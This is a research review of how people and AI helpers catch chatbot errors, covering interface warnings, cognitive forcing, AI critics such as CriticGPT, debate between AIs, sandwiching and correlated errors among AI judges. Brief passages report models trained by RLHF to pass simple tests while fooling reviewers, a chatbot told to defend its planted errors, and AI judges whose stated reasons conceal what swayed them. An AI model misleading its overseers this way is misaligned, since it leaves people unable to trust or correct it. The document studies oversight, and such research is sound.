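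Records from software projects show that people rarely comment on AI-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found no review for 61% of them, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%, though someone may have read the others without commenting. AI authorship doesn't fully explain the low rate. In projects that had pull requests from both people and AI, the published counts imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the AI's and 31% of the humans'. But about a quarter of reviewers' comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% for changes written by people.

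### Why the studies disagree

Most of these studies compared at most one form of expertise, and some compared none.

| Study | Knowledge of the subject | Knowledge of how models fail | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Three levels of experience compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| Doctors in Pakistan | All were doctors | All had 20 hours of training | 75 minutes for six cases |
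| Chanda and colleagues | Nearly all were specialists | Not compared | Not compared |
| Shekar and colleagues | Separate ratings from laypeople and physicians | Some physicians knew which answers were AI's | Not compared |
| Pathologists | All were specialists | Not compared | With and without time pressure |
| Kabir and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity compared | Not compared | 20 minutes in total |
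| Kaufman and colleagues | Programming experience compared | Use of language models compared | Participants set their own pace |
| First Proof referees | All were mathematicians | Not compared | Not compared |

Experience helped the radiologists but not the programmers, possibly because they had to spot different kinds of error. Experienced radiologists have rated thousands of mammograms, so they have practiced the skill needed to recognize a wrong rating. Years of writing Python don't necessarily include much practice at finding logical slips in assertions. Also, the programmers were 27 on average, so few had decades of experience.

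More time doesn't always help either. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 30-second limit made it harder for people to recover from a wrong answer, but time pressure made the pathologists less susceptible to advice that confirmed their mistakes. People need time to solve a puzzle, whereas a pathologist who has already made an estimate may use the extra time to take in the AI's agreement.

People with more time can still miss more errors if the errors are harder to spot. Kabir and colleagues' participants had about four minutes per question and missed 39% of the errors. Wen and colleagues' student programmers had up to ten minutes per program but missed 48% of the errors after RLHF had trained the model to pass simple tests.

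## Which changes to the interface or the task help people catch errors?

Marking doubtful facts and showing search results beside an answer can both help people catch a chatbot's errors, at least in favourable conditions. Warnings, delays and other obstacles more often make people sceptical of right and wrong answers alike. Many of these measures also take time, and people tend to like the chatbot less when it has them.

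Microsoft (2024) gives designers tips for fostering appropriate reliance. A measure that does this should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones. A warning that scared the woman in Leeds away from every answer would have stopped her from buying the policy, but it would also have made her reject the right answers.

### Marking the doubtful facts

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first compared an AI search tool with an ordinary search engine. They asked 90 Americans to choose between two cars for a delivery business, five times in a row. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered questions in prose, while others used Bing, which returned a list of links.

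The model handled the first four pairs well. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the model often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller.

| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, fifth pair | 93% | 47% |
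| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The AI tool gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer about the last pair of cars. All 27 chose the wrong car, and none went back to check a measurement. The other 24 got accurate information, often because they had put the question in their own words or split it into smaller questions, and all 24 chose correctly. Nobody caught the tool's mistake, so the 47% success rate reflects how often the tool gave people the right information. People rated the two tools about equally reliable.

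In the second experiment, 120 people all used the same AI tool, now running on the older GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability the model gave to each token. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green.

The groups did about equally well on the first two pairs of cars, where the model was mostly right. On the third pair, where its first answer was often wrong, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours. The marks helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people who saw marks and began with one question comparing both cars, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up on the third pair, compared with 5 of 24 on the second.

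The conditions were unusually favourable, however. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every question except the first about the third pair, so the wrong figures were likely to appear in red, and asking again usually produced the right ones. In ordinary use, a model may be confident in its mistake or repeat it when asked again. Even in the study's conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw marks chose the wrong car.

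In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, shading uncertain words didn't improve accuracy and increased agreement with the AI. This may be partly because a token's probability depends on wording as well as facts. If a model is equally likely to write "mandatory", "compulsory" or "required", each word has a low probability even though all three express the same rule. There are fewer ways to write a measurement, so a low probability is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the figure itself.

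### Search results beside the answer

A designer can put other sources in front of the reader instead of marking doubtful facts. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 Americans each rated the accuracy of nine AI answers, of which three were accurate, three contained a minor error and three contained a major one. One group saw only the questions and answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to search the web themselves, using either a query the researchers had already typed in or one of their own.

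| Average rating (out of 5) | No search results | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of answers with a minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of answers with a major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Overall rating of the AI | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Showing people search results and having them search for themselves both lowered belief in wrong answers without lowering belief in right ones. The gap in ratings between accurate answers and those with a minor error roughly doubled, from 0.32 points without results to 0.62 with results shown and 0.74 with people's own searches. Only people who searched for themselves rated accurate answers higher than the group without results did. The results were about equally relevant and correct in both search groups, so Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious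 when an AI supplies the evidence for its own answer.

Participants gave ratings rather than making decisions, and even with search results, they rated answers with minor errors above the midpoint of the scale. They also either had the evidence on the screen or had to look for it, whereas people using a chatbot at home can ignore its links.

The search results also lowered people's ratings of the AI, which was reasonable because two thirds of its answers were wrong and the results exposed this. With a more accurate chatbot, the results would usually confirm the answer, and its ratings might not fall. But a developer who compared only the overall ratings in this experiment would conclude that the search results had made the product worse.

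### Who checks, and why

Most people who use a chatbot can also search the web. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether that is enough to help them catch the chatbot's errors. In the study, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown beside an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answers were wrong half the time. People could click a web search button or use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

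People still relied on the chatbot when they could search the web. They opened at least one other page for more than 60% of the questions, but their odds of answering correctly were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right. The experiment had no group without web search, so it can't show how much the search option helped.

People checked mostly out of habit. Not counting AI tools, 82 participants opened other web pages for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. Whether an answer was right made no reliable difference to whether they checked it. People were more likely to check if they trusted chatbots less or thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Many wrote that they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but this is a poor guide when wrong answers sound much like right ones.

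Trust in the chatbot and doubts about its ability each affected acceptance of right and wrong answers in the same direction. People with more trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who knew more terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong and not reliably worse when it was right, although knowing the terms may not be what helped them.

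Half the participants had a warm chatbot, which used emojis, praised the question and offered to explore the topic further. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with this version as with the neutral one. The estimated increase for right answers was almost as large, but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers, but warmth may make people agree more with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

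Opening more web pages didn't predict better answers either. People who consulted other AI tools more often did better overall, but not particularly on the questions where they consulted them most, so the difference may be due to the kind of person who uses these tools.

Web pages probably helped less in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues than in the one by Nahar and colleagues because the questions were harder to look up. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, such as which country has the most forest per person. The right answer was Suriname, but the chatbot answered French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a French territory. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer.

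### Answering first, or having to wait

If people won't check unprompted, the interface can make them stop and think. Features that do this are called cognitive forcing functions. In medicine, they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their experiment used a simulated AI, not a chatbot. The 199 participants had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in each photographed meal, and the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time.

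Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The table combines these three delayed designs because their results did not reliably differ.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
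| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The estimates in the second row are calculated from the other rows and the AI's accuracy. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. It also didn't improve their overall results, apparently because they made less use of right advice. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same figures would mean people chose correctly about 65% of the time with cognitive forcing and 69% without it.

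The benefit also depended partly on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it more chose both the right ingredient to replace and its best replacement in 11% of cases with cognitive forcing, compared with 2% without it. For those who enjoy it less, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient.

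Experiments with chatbots show that answering a question before getting a chatbot's advice is not enough to make people catch its errors. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, many students gave up a correct first answer after talking to a chatbot. The experiment had no comparison group that got the advice straight away, so it can't show whether answering first made the students harder to persuade.

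### Warnings and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, tested three further measures on 400 Americans. Participants answered each question once before seeing advice from GPT-4o. Two questions were logic problems from the entrance test for American law schools, and two asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. One group saw the ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth group's advice argued for an option without naming it, or left out the final step of the calculation.

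The table shows the results for logic problems where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The d' (discrimination) values were calculated from the published averages.

| Form of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
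| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

All three measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but highlighting and implicit answers probably did so by making people more sceptical in general. If 90 of every 100 pieces of disputed advice were right, highlighting would lead people to reject about 13 more right pieces and only about two more wrong ones.

Only the reminder passed the test, and the evidence for it is weak. Bo and colleagues made dozens of comparisons, so a few could look significant by chance. On the jar estimates, the reminder did not reliably improve how well people told good advice from bad. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, and a sentence that appears under every answer is easy to ignore after a few weeks. Bo and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people stop noticing alarms after frequent false ones.

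Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which warnings also helped people tell accurate AI answers from invented ones. But most chatbot users have seen such warnings many times, and a general warning doesn't show them which claim to check.

### What checking costs

Measures that make people check answers usually slow them down. In the first car experiment, people with ordinary search spent 1.8 minutes longer on each decision than people with the AI tool. Suppose a chatbot gets one question in 20 wrong in the way the AI tool did on the fifth pair, and does as well as ordinary search on the rest. Over 100 questions, using ordinary search instead would prevent about 2.3 wrong choices and take three hours longer, or nearly 80 minutes for each mistake avoided. The extra time would be worthwhile for decisions about hospital cover, but not for most everyday questions.

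People also tend to dislike these measures. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, all three lowered ratings of the advice's helpfulness, and highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate. Implicit answers nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice for the jar estimates. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Coloured marks in the car experiment were a partial exception, because they took extra time mainly when there was something to check. People rated the experience slightly lower with them on average (3.7 and 3.9, against 4.2 for plain text), but the difference could be due to chance.

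A company that chooses features by how much users like them may therefore reject the ones that expose errors. Paying people for right answers, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, gives them a reason to put up with inconvenient features, but ordinary users don't get paid to check answers.

### Recognising overreliance from behaviour

An interface could avoid much of this drawback if it intervened only when someone was relying on the chatbot too much. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of overreliance in the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people. Participants used a chatbot that gave them planted errors while they ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the more of these errors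 remained in a person's final work, the higher their overreliance score. For the rankings, the score compared their results with and without the chatbot.

The researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Of 154 groups, 54 met their standards for consistency, and 18 of those were clearly linked to high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

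- When planning the trip, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- People with low scores often read the task carefully before they turned to the chatbot.
- When ranking items, people with high scores went back to the chatbot for each one. People with low scores read its answer once, then did the ranking themselves.
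- When summarising the article, people with high scores moved large blocks of text, while people with low scores changed individual words and sentences.
- Some people with high scores paused and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer anyway.

In the last pattern, people took their doubts back to the chatbot. One person objected to its recommendation of matches on the moon because there is no air there. The researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, so asking it again was no real check, and doubt alone didn't protect the people who did so.

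Liu and colleagues suggest responses to each pattern. For example, when someone pastes a lot of text, the interface could highlight names and numbers to check. They haven't tested these responses, and they acknowledge that they have too little data to predict who is overrelying.

A bigger problem is that every participant's chatbot gave wrong information. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will keep more of the errors in them, but would keep just as much correct information from an accurate chatbot. The recordings may therefore identify people who rely on the chatbot a lot, whether or not they should. To find out, researchers would need to record people doing the same tasks with an accurate chatbot.

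## Can a second AI help people judge an answer?

A second AI can help people find a chatbot's errors, most clearly when it points to something they can check for themselves. When it also gives a conclusion, people often adopt its mistakes. Debates between two AIs have helped people in some experiments and made no difference in others.

The person judging an answer often knows less about the subject than the system that wrote it. The woman in Leeds can't check a claim about Schengen rules from memory, and a developer can't hire a specialist for every reply it uses in training. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of reliably supervising a model that can do more than its supervisors. Most proposals give the supervisor an AI assistant, but the assistant can be wrong too.

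### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed studying the problem with a method called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task that a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. At the end, experts provide the correct answers so that the researcher can measure how well the non-experts did. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all experts, except that experts can still catch their mistakes.

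Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with an unreliable Anthropic model about specialised exam questions, or about short stories they had only five minutes to consult.

| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
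|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants found ways to test the model's answers. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the chat each time to expose contradictions. Others asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up.

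The results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues hired ten but left out the best performer on each task, who had beaten the model without help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor wouldn't. Even so, when their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model towards a document they can't fully specify, and an expert judges how well the result matches what the non-experts wanted.

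### Critics that point out flaws

A critic is a model that reads a question and an answer and lists possible problems with the answer. A human reviewer then decides which criticisms to accept. A critic is useful if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. The woman in Leeds might never think to ask who the insurance rule covers, but if a critic wrote "this applies only to people who need a visa", she could look that up in a minute.

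Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested an early AI critic at OpenAI. They asked people to list as many flaws as they could in short summaries, with or without up to eight criticisms from the model. Some summaries contained a deliberate error that the writer had made hard to detect. People found 45% of these errors with the critic and 27% without it.

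The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid with the critic (71%) as without it (73%). But people listed more criticisms when they had the critic's help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the published averages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to about 0.4.

Two years later, OpenAI trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, to review computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the method:

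1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They had an existing critic to test the bugs on, and aimed for ones that it missed at least one time in three.
2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code and rated their quality.
3. OpenAI used these ratings to train the critic through RLHF.

Unlike raters in ordinary RLHF, these contractors knew about at least one real error in each altered program, so a critique that sounded good but missed the bug was less likely to get a high rating.

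CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, and did so much more often than people. McAleese and colleagues found that the two tendencies went together, because a critique that makes more points is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. They could adjust the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

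reward model's score + w × number of passages criticised

A larger w favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which balance would help human raters most.

Reviewers could also start from the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. The resulting reviews were more complete than those people wrote alone. They were no more complete than the critic's own reviews but contained fewer invented problems. People therefore contributed mainly by removing invented problems, and they seldom added comments.

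McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a person who read its criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without criticisms, a second rater gave equally low ratings to 6% of answers called flawless. This comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a false criticism.

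False alarms, like hedges, do more harm when most answers are right. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the critic will correctly flag an average of four answers in every 100 and wrongly flag 9.5, so a reviewer who trusts every flag would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

OpenAI took this into account when it built a code reviewer for everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain that they accepted missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Their aim was to maximise the expected value of each comment:

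P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

OpenAI's AI code reviewer can search the whole project and run code, which in OpenAI's tests helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. It commented on 36% of the proposed changes that OpenAI's Codex had written by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. That suggests many comments were useful, but authors can also follow bad advice, and OpenAI reported no controlled comparison with human reviewers working alone.

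A model without such training may be a poor critic. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models acting as peer reviewers caught only a small fraction of 145 planted errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found.

### Help that passes on mistakes

A fact-checking assistant can give people evidence, a verdict or both. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, with separate groups seeing different parts of an AI fact-checker's report. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

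Showing people only search results and selected quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, these people were correct 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64% against 62%). People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did reliably worse than people without help when it was wrong.

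Evidence had helped the raters earlier, but it made no reliable difference in a later round, when they had become better at the task. Showing them the full report, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 3,957 questions about topics such as facts, bias, deception and unsafe plans. Three people judged each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's verdict. Some judges saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons. Others worked with Gemini, which split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

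The first column of figures below is calculated from the others and the models' accuracy.

| Form of help | Right when that model was right | Right when that model was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 84% | 21% | 61.7% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 78% | 36% | 62.5% |
| Task divided up by Gemini | 89% | 22% | 64.5% |

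Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the groups with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors, which is a serious problem if their job is to catch those errors. Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. On a set of questions about lying, Sonnet's favourite candidate was sometimes wrong when another was right. In those cases, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though the screen didn't show which one Sonnet favoured. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the gap.

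### Debate, step by step

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AIs should argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One chatbot might tell the woman in Leeds that she needs insurance, and the other might reply by quoting the rule about visas. Even without knowing the law, she could see that the quotation contradicts the claim. The proposal works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

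In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't.

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, one of them right, and states how likely each seems.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement at the same time. Each argues for an assigned answer.
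3. The judge replies with questions or comments and updated probabilities.
4. Each debater responds in up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations from the story. The software highlights these so that the judge knows they are genuine.
5. The judge asks for another round or ends the debate. Afterwards, everyone learns the right answer.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who gives the right answer 80% after three extra rounds scores −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47. The first term rewards honest probabilities, and the second discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

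Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer chosen at random, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate was no better than consultancy. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough to argue well or to deceive.

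The judges' mistakes also suggest that the experts' skill matters. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52% of the errors came from experts who obscured the relevant evidence. With more skilled experts, errors from missed arguments or evidence should become rarer, and errors from obscured evidence more common.

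### Why early debates didn't help

Two earlier experiments used questions from the same collection and found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one argument for each answer in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). In the second experiment, judges who saw only quotations from the story answered 75% of questions correctly and 18% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments got 72% right and 21% wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

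Parrish and colleagues let judges look through the story for up to five minutes, so they could find evidence without the arguments. In the later experiment, judges could not see the story and had only the debaters as a source. Before 91% of the debates, judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right, so they had almost no idea which was correct.

Quotations probably also explain part of the difference. In the two-turn experiment, even the comparison group had quotations, so the experiment tested how much arguments help judges who already have evidence. In the later experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges learned what was in the story only through verified quotations, and the experiment tested how much adding an opponent helps judges who are hearing from an unreliable expert. Debate could help those judges even if arguments add nothing to evidence.

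Michael and colleagues' judges also had more control and more practice. They could question the debaters, decide when to stop and learn from each result. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. The comparison with consultancy wasn't fully controlled, since the team introduced consultancy only after several months of debates.

Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that AI debaters could help too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and other research on debate. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see, and helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. Without such a text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

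### Newer debates with human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debates between two AIs helped people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately with debate than with advice from a single AI, and fewer abandoned a right answer. The benefits were largest for people with mainstream views, though debate also made sceptics less overconfident.

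Jain and colleagues tried a simpler format in their fact-checking experiments. One group saw two AI reports on each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. This group did about as well as people without help, whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the reports. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, paired arguments from GPT-3.5 also did little to help people tell true from false.

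Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment with human judges, which had 507 participants in five conditions. The topics were technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate but fell from 51% to 49% after consultancy.

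The debate group's improvement is encouraging, but some of it may be a drift back towards the average, because the group started below the 50% that guessing would give. The final 9-point gap between debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance, since, judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 people.

Combining several people's judgements gave better results. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate together did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

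### When the helper makes the same mistakes

Critics and debates help only when flaws are easier to check than to find. A genuine quotation, a failed test or a contradiction meets this condition. An objection that rests on an obscure fact doesn't, because the reader has to take the critic's word for it, just as she had to take the chatbot's. Prover–verifier training tries to make answers easier to check from the start.

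The helper must also notice errors that the first model doesn't. Suppose a chatbot and its reviewer are each wrong on a share p of true-or-false questions. If φ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

If a chatbot and a second AI reviewing its answers are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the reviewer misses only 10% of the chatbot's errors. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors. With the same 10% error rates, a reviewer with that correlation would miss 64% of the chatbot's errors. The correlation between people's errors and the models' was 0.41, so a human reviewer who was also wrong 10% of the time would miss 47%. A person can therefore be a more useful reviewer than a second AI even if they are no more accurate.

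A second AI may share the first one's errors even if it is a better model or comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge other models' answers, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The results may differ because the first paper tested models on multiple-choice questions and the second on judging which answer was better. If five AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one judge's verdict.

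A second AI may not catch the first one's mistakes, even if it is a different type of system. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, which belongs to a cheaper and faster class of AI judges. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Some of these errors may come from unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human raters rather than a shared fault in the models.

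AI judges can also respond to cues unrelated to an answer's quality. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better of two texts, each with an invented label, then swapped the labels and asked again. On factual explanations, GPT-4o was 30 percentage points more likely to choose a text when it was labelled "2025" and its rival "1950" than when the labels were reversed. On creative writing, the same swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points. Judges also favoured texts labelled as written by experts or educated people.

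A date can be a reasonable clue to whether a factual explanation is current, but it is hard to see why it should matter for a story. All six models are old, so newer judges may be less easily swayed. The more lasting concern is that the judges' written reasons seldom revealed the dates' influence, so a person who read only those reasons would usually not have known about it. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates. Two other models often did on factual questions, but the labels still swayed their verdicts.

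## What does human review of AI answers achieve in practice?

Suppose an employee of a travel company reviews 1,000 chatbot replies before customers see them, and 20 of the replies (2%) are wrong. The reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong replies and 97% of the correct ones. Review then reduces the number of wrong replies that reach customers from 20 to 12, a 40% drop, but the reviewer also rejects about 29 correct replies. Nearly four in five of the rejected replies are therefore correct.

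The value of this depends on what happens to the rejected replies. If a colleague checks them again, rejecting good replies only takes extra time. If the reviewer writes replacements, some of those may be wrong. If more than 27% of the replacements for good replies are wrong, customers get more wrong replies than before, even if the reviewer corrects all eight errors caught.

### Improving the reviewer or the model

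For N answers, with p the share that are right, F the share of wrong answers the reviewer accepts and H the share of right answers accepted:

wrong answers that pass = N × (1 − p) × F

right answers rejected = N × p × (1 − H)

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 answers.

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that pass | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
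| Starting point (F = 60%, H = 97%) | 20 | 12 | 29 | 1.2% |
| Better reviewer (F = 30%, H = 97%) | 20 | 6 | 29 | 0.6% |
| More sceptical reviewer (F = 30%, H = 87%) | 20 | 6 | 127 | 0.7% |
| Better model, same reviewer | 5 | 3 | 30 | 0.3% |
| Better model, more trusting reviewer (F = 76%, H = 99%) | 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.4% |

The sceptical and trusting reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the original reviewer does, and differ only in how readily they accept an answer. The sceptical reviewer rejects as many wrong answers as the better reviewer, but also rejects nearly 100 more right ones.

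Reviewers also spend more time per error caught as the model improves. At three minutes an answer, reviewing 1,000 answers takes 50 hours. The original reviewer catches eight errors in that time, or about one every six hours. With the better model, the same reviewer catches two, or one every 25 hours.

A large improvement in the model can prevent more errors than a reviewer does. Once fewer than 1.2% of its answers are wrong, customers see fewer errors without review than they did with the old model and a reviewer. A small improvement may not help customers if the reviewer also starts accepting a larger share of the errors. For example, if the number of errors falls from 20 to 15 but the reviewer now accepts 80% of them, 12 still reach customers.

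### Are the remaining errors harder to catch?

The share of errors that people accept can rise simply because developers fix the obvious ones first. Suppose 10 of the original 20 errors are obvious and the reviewer accepts 30% of them, while the other 10 are subtle and the reviewer accepts 90%. If the next model makes only the subtle errors, the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 90%, although no error has become more convincing. The number of errors that reach customers falls by only a quarter, from 12 to 9, even though the model makes half as many.

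The best-known evidence on successive models comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024). They tested 32 models from three families, ranging from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to the GPT-4 of 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers scored each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

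Larger models and models trained to follow instructions gave more right answers. But the instruction-trained models also gave more wrong answers than models without that training, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Zhou and colleagues track this change with essentially the same "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis now publishes.

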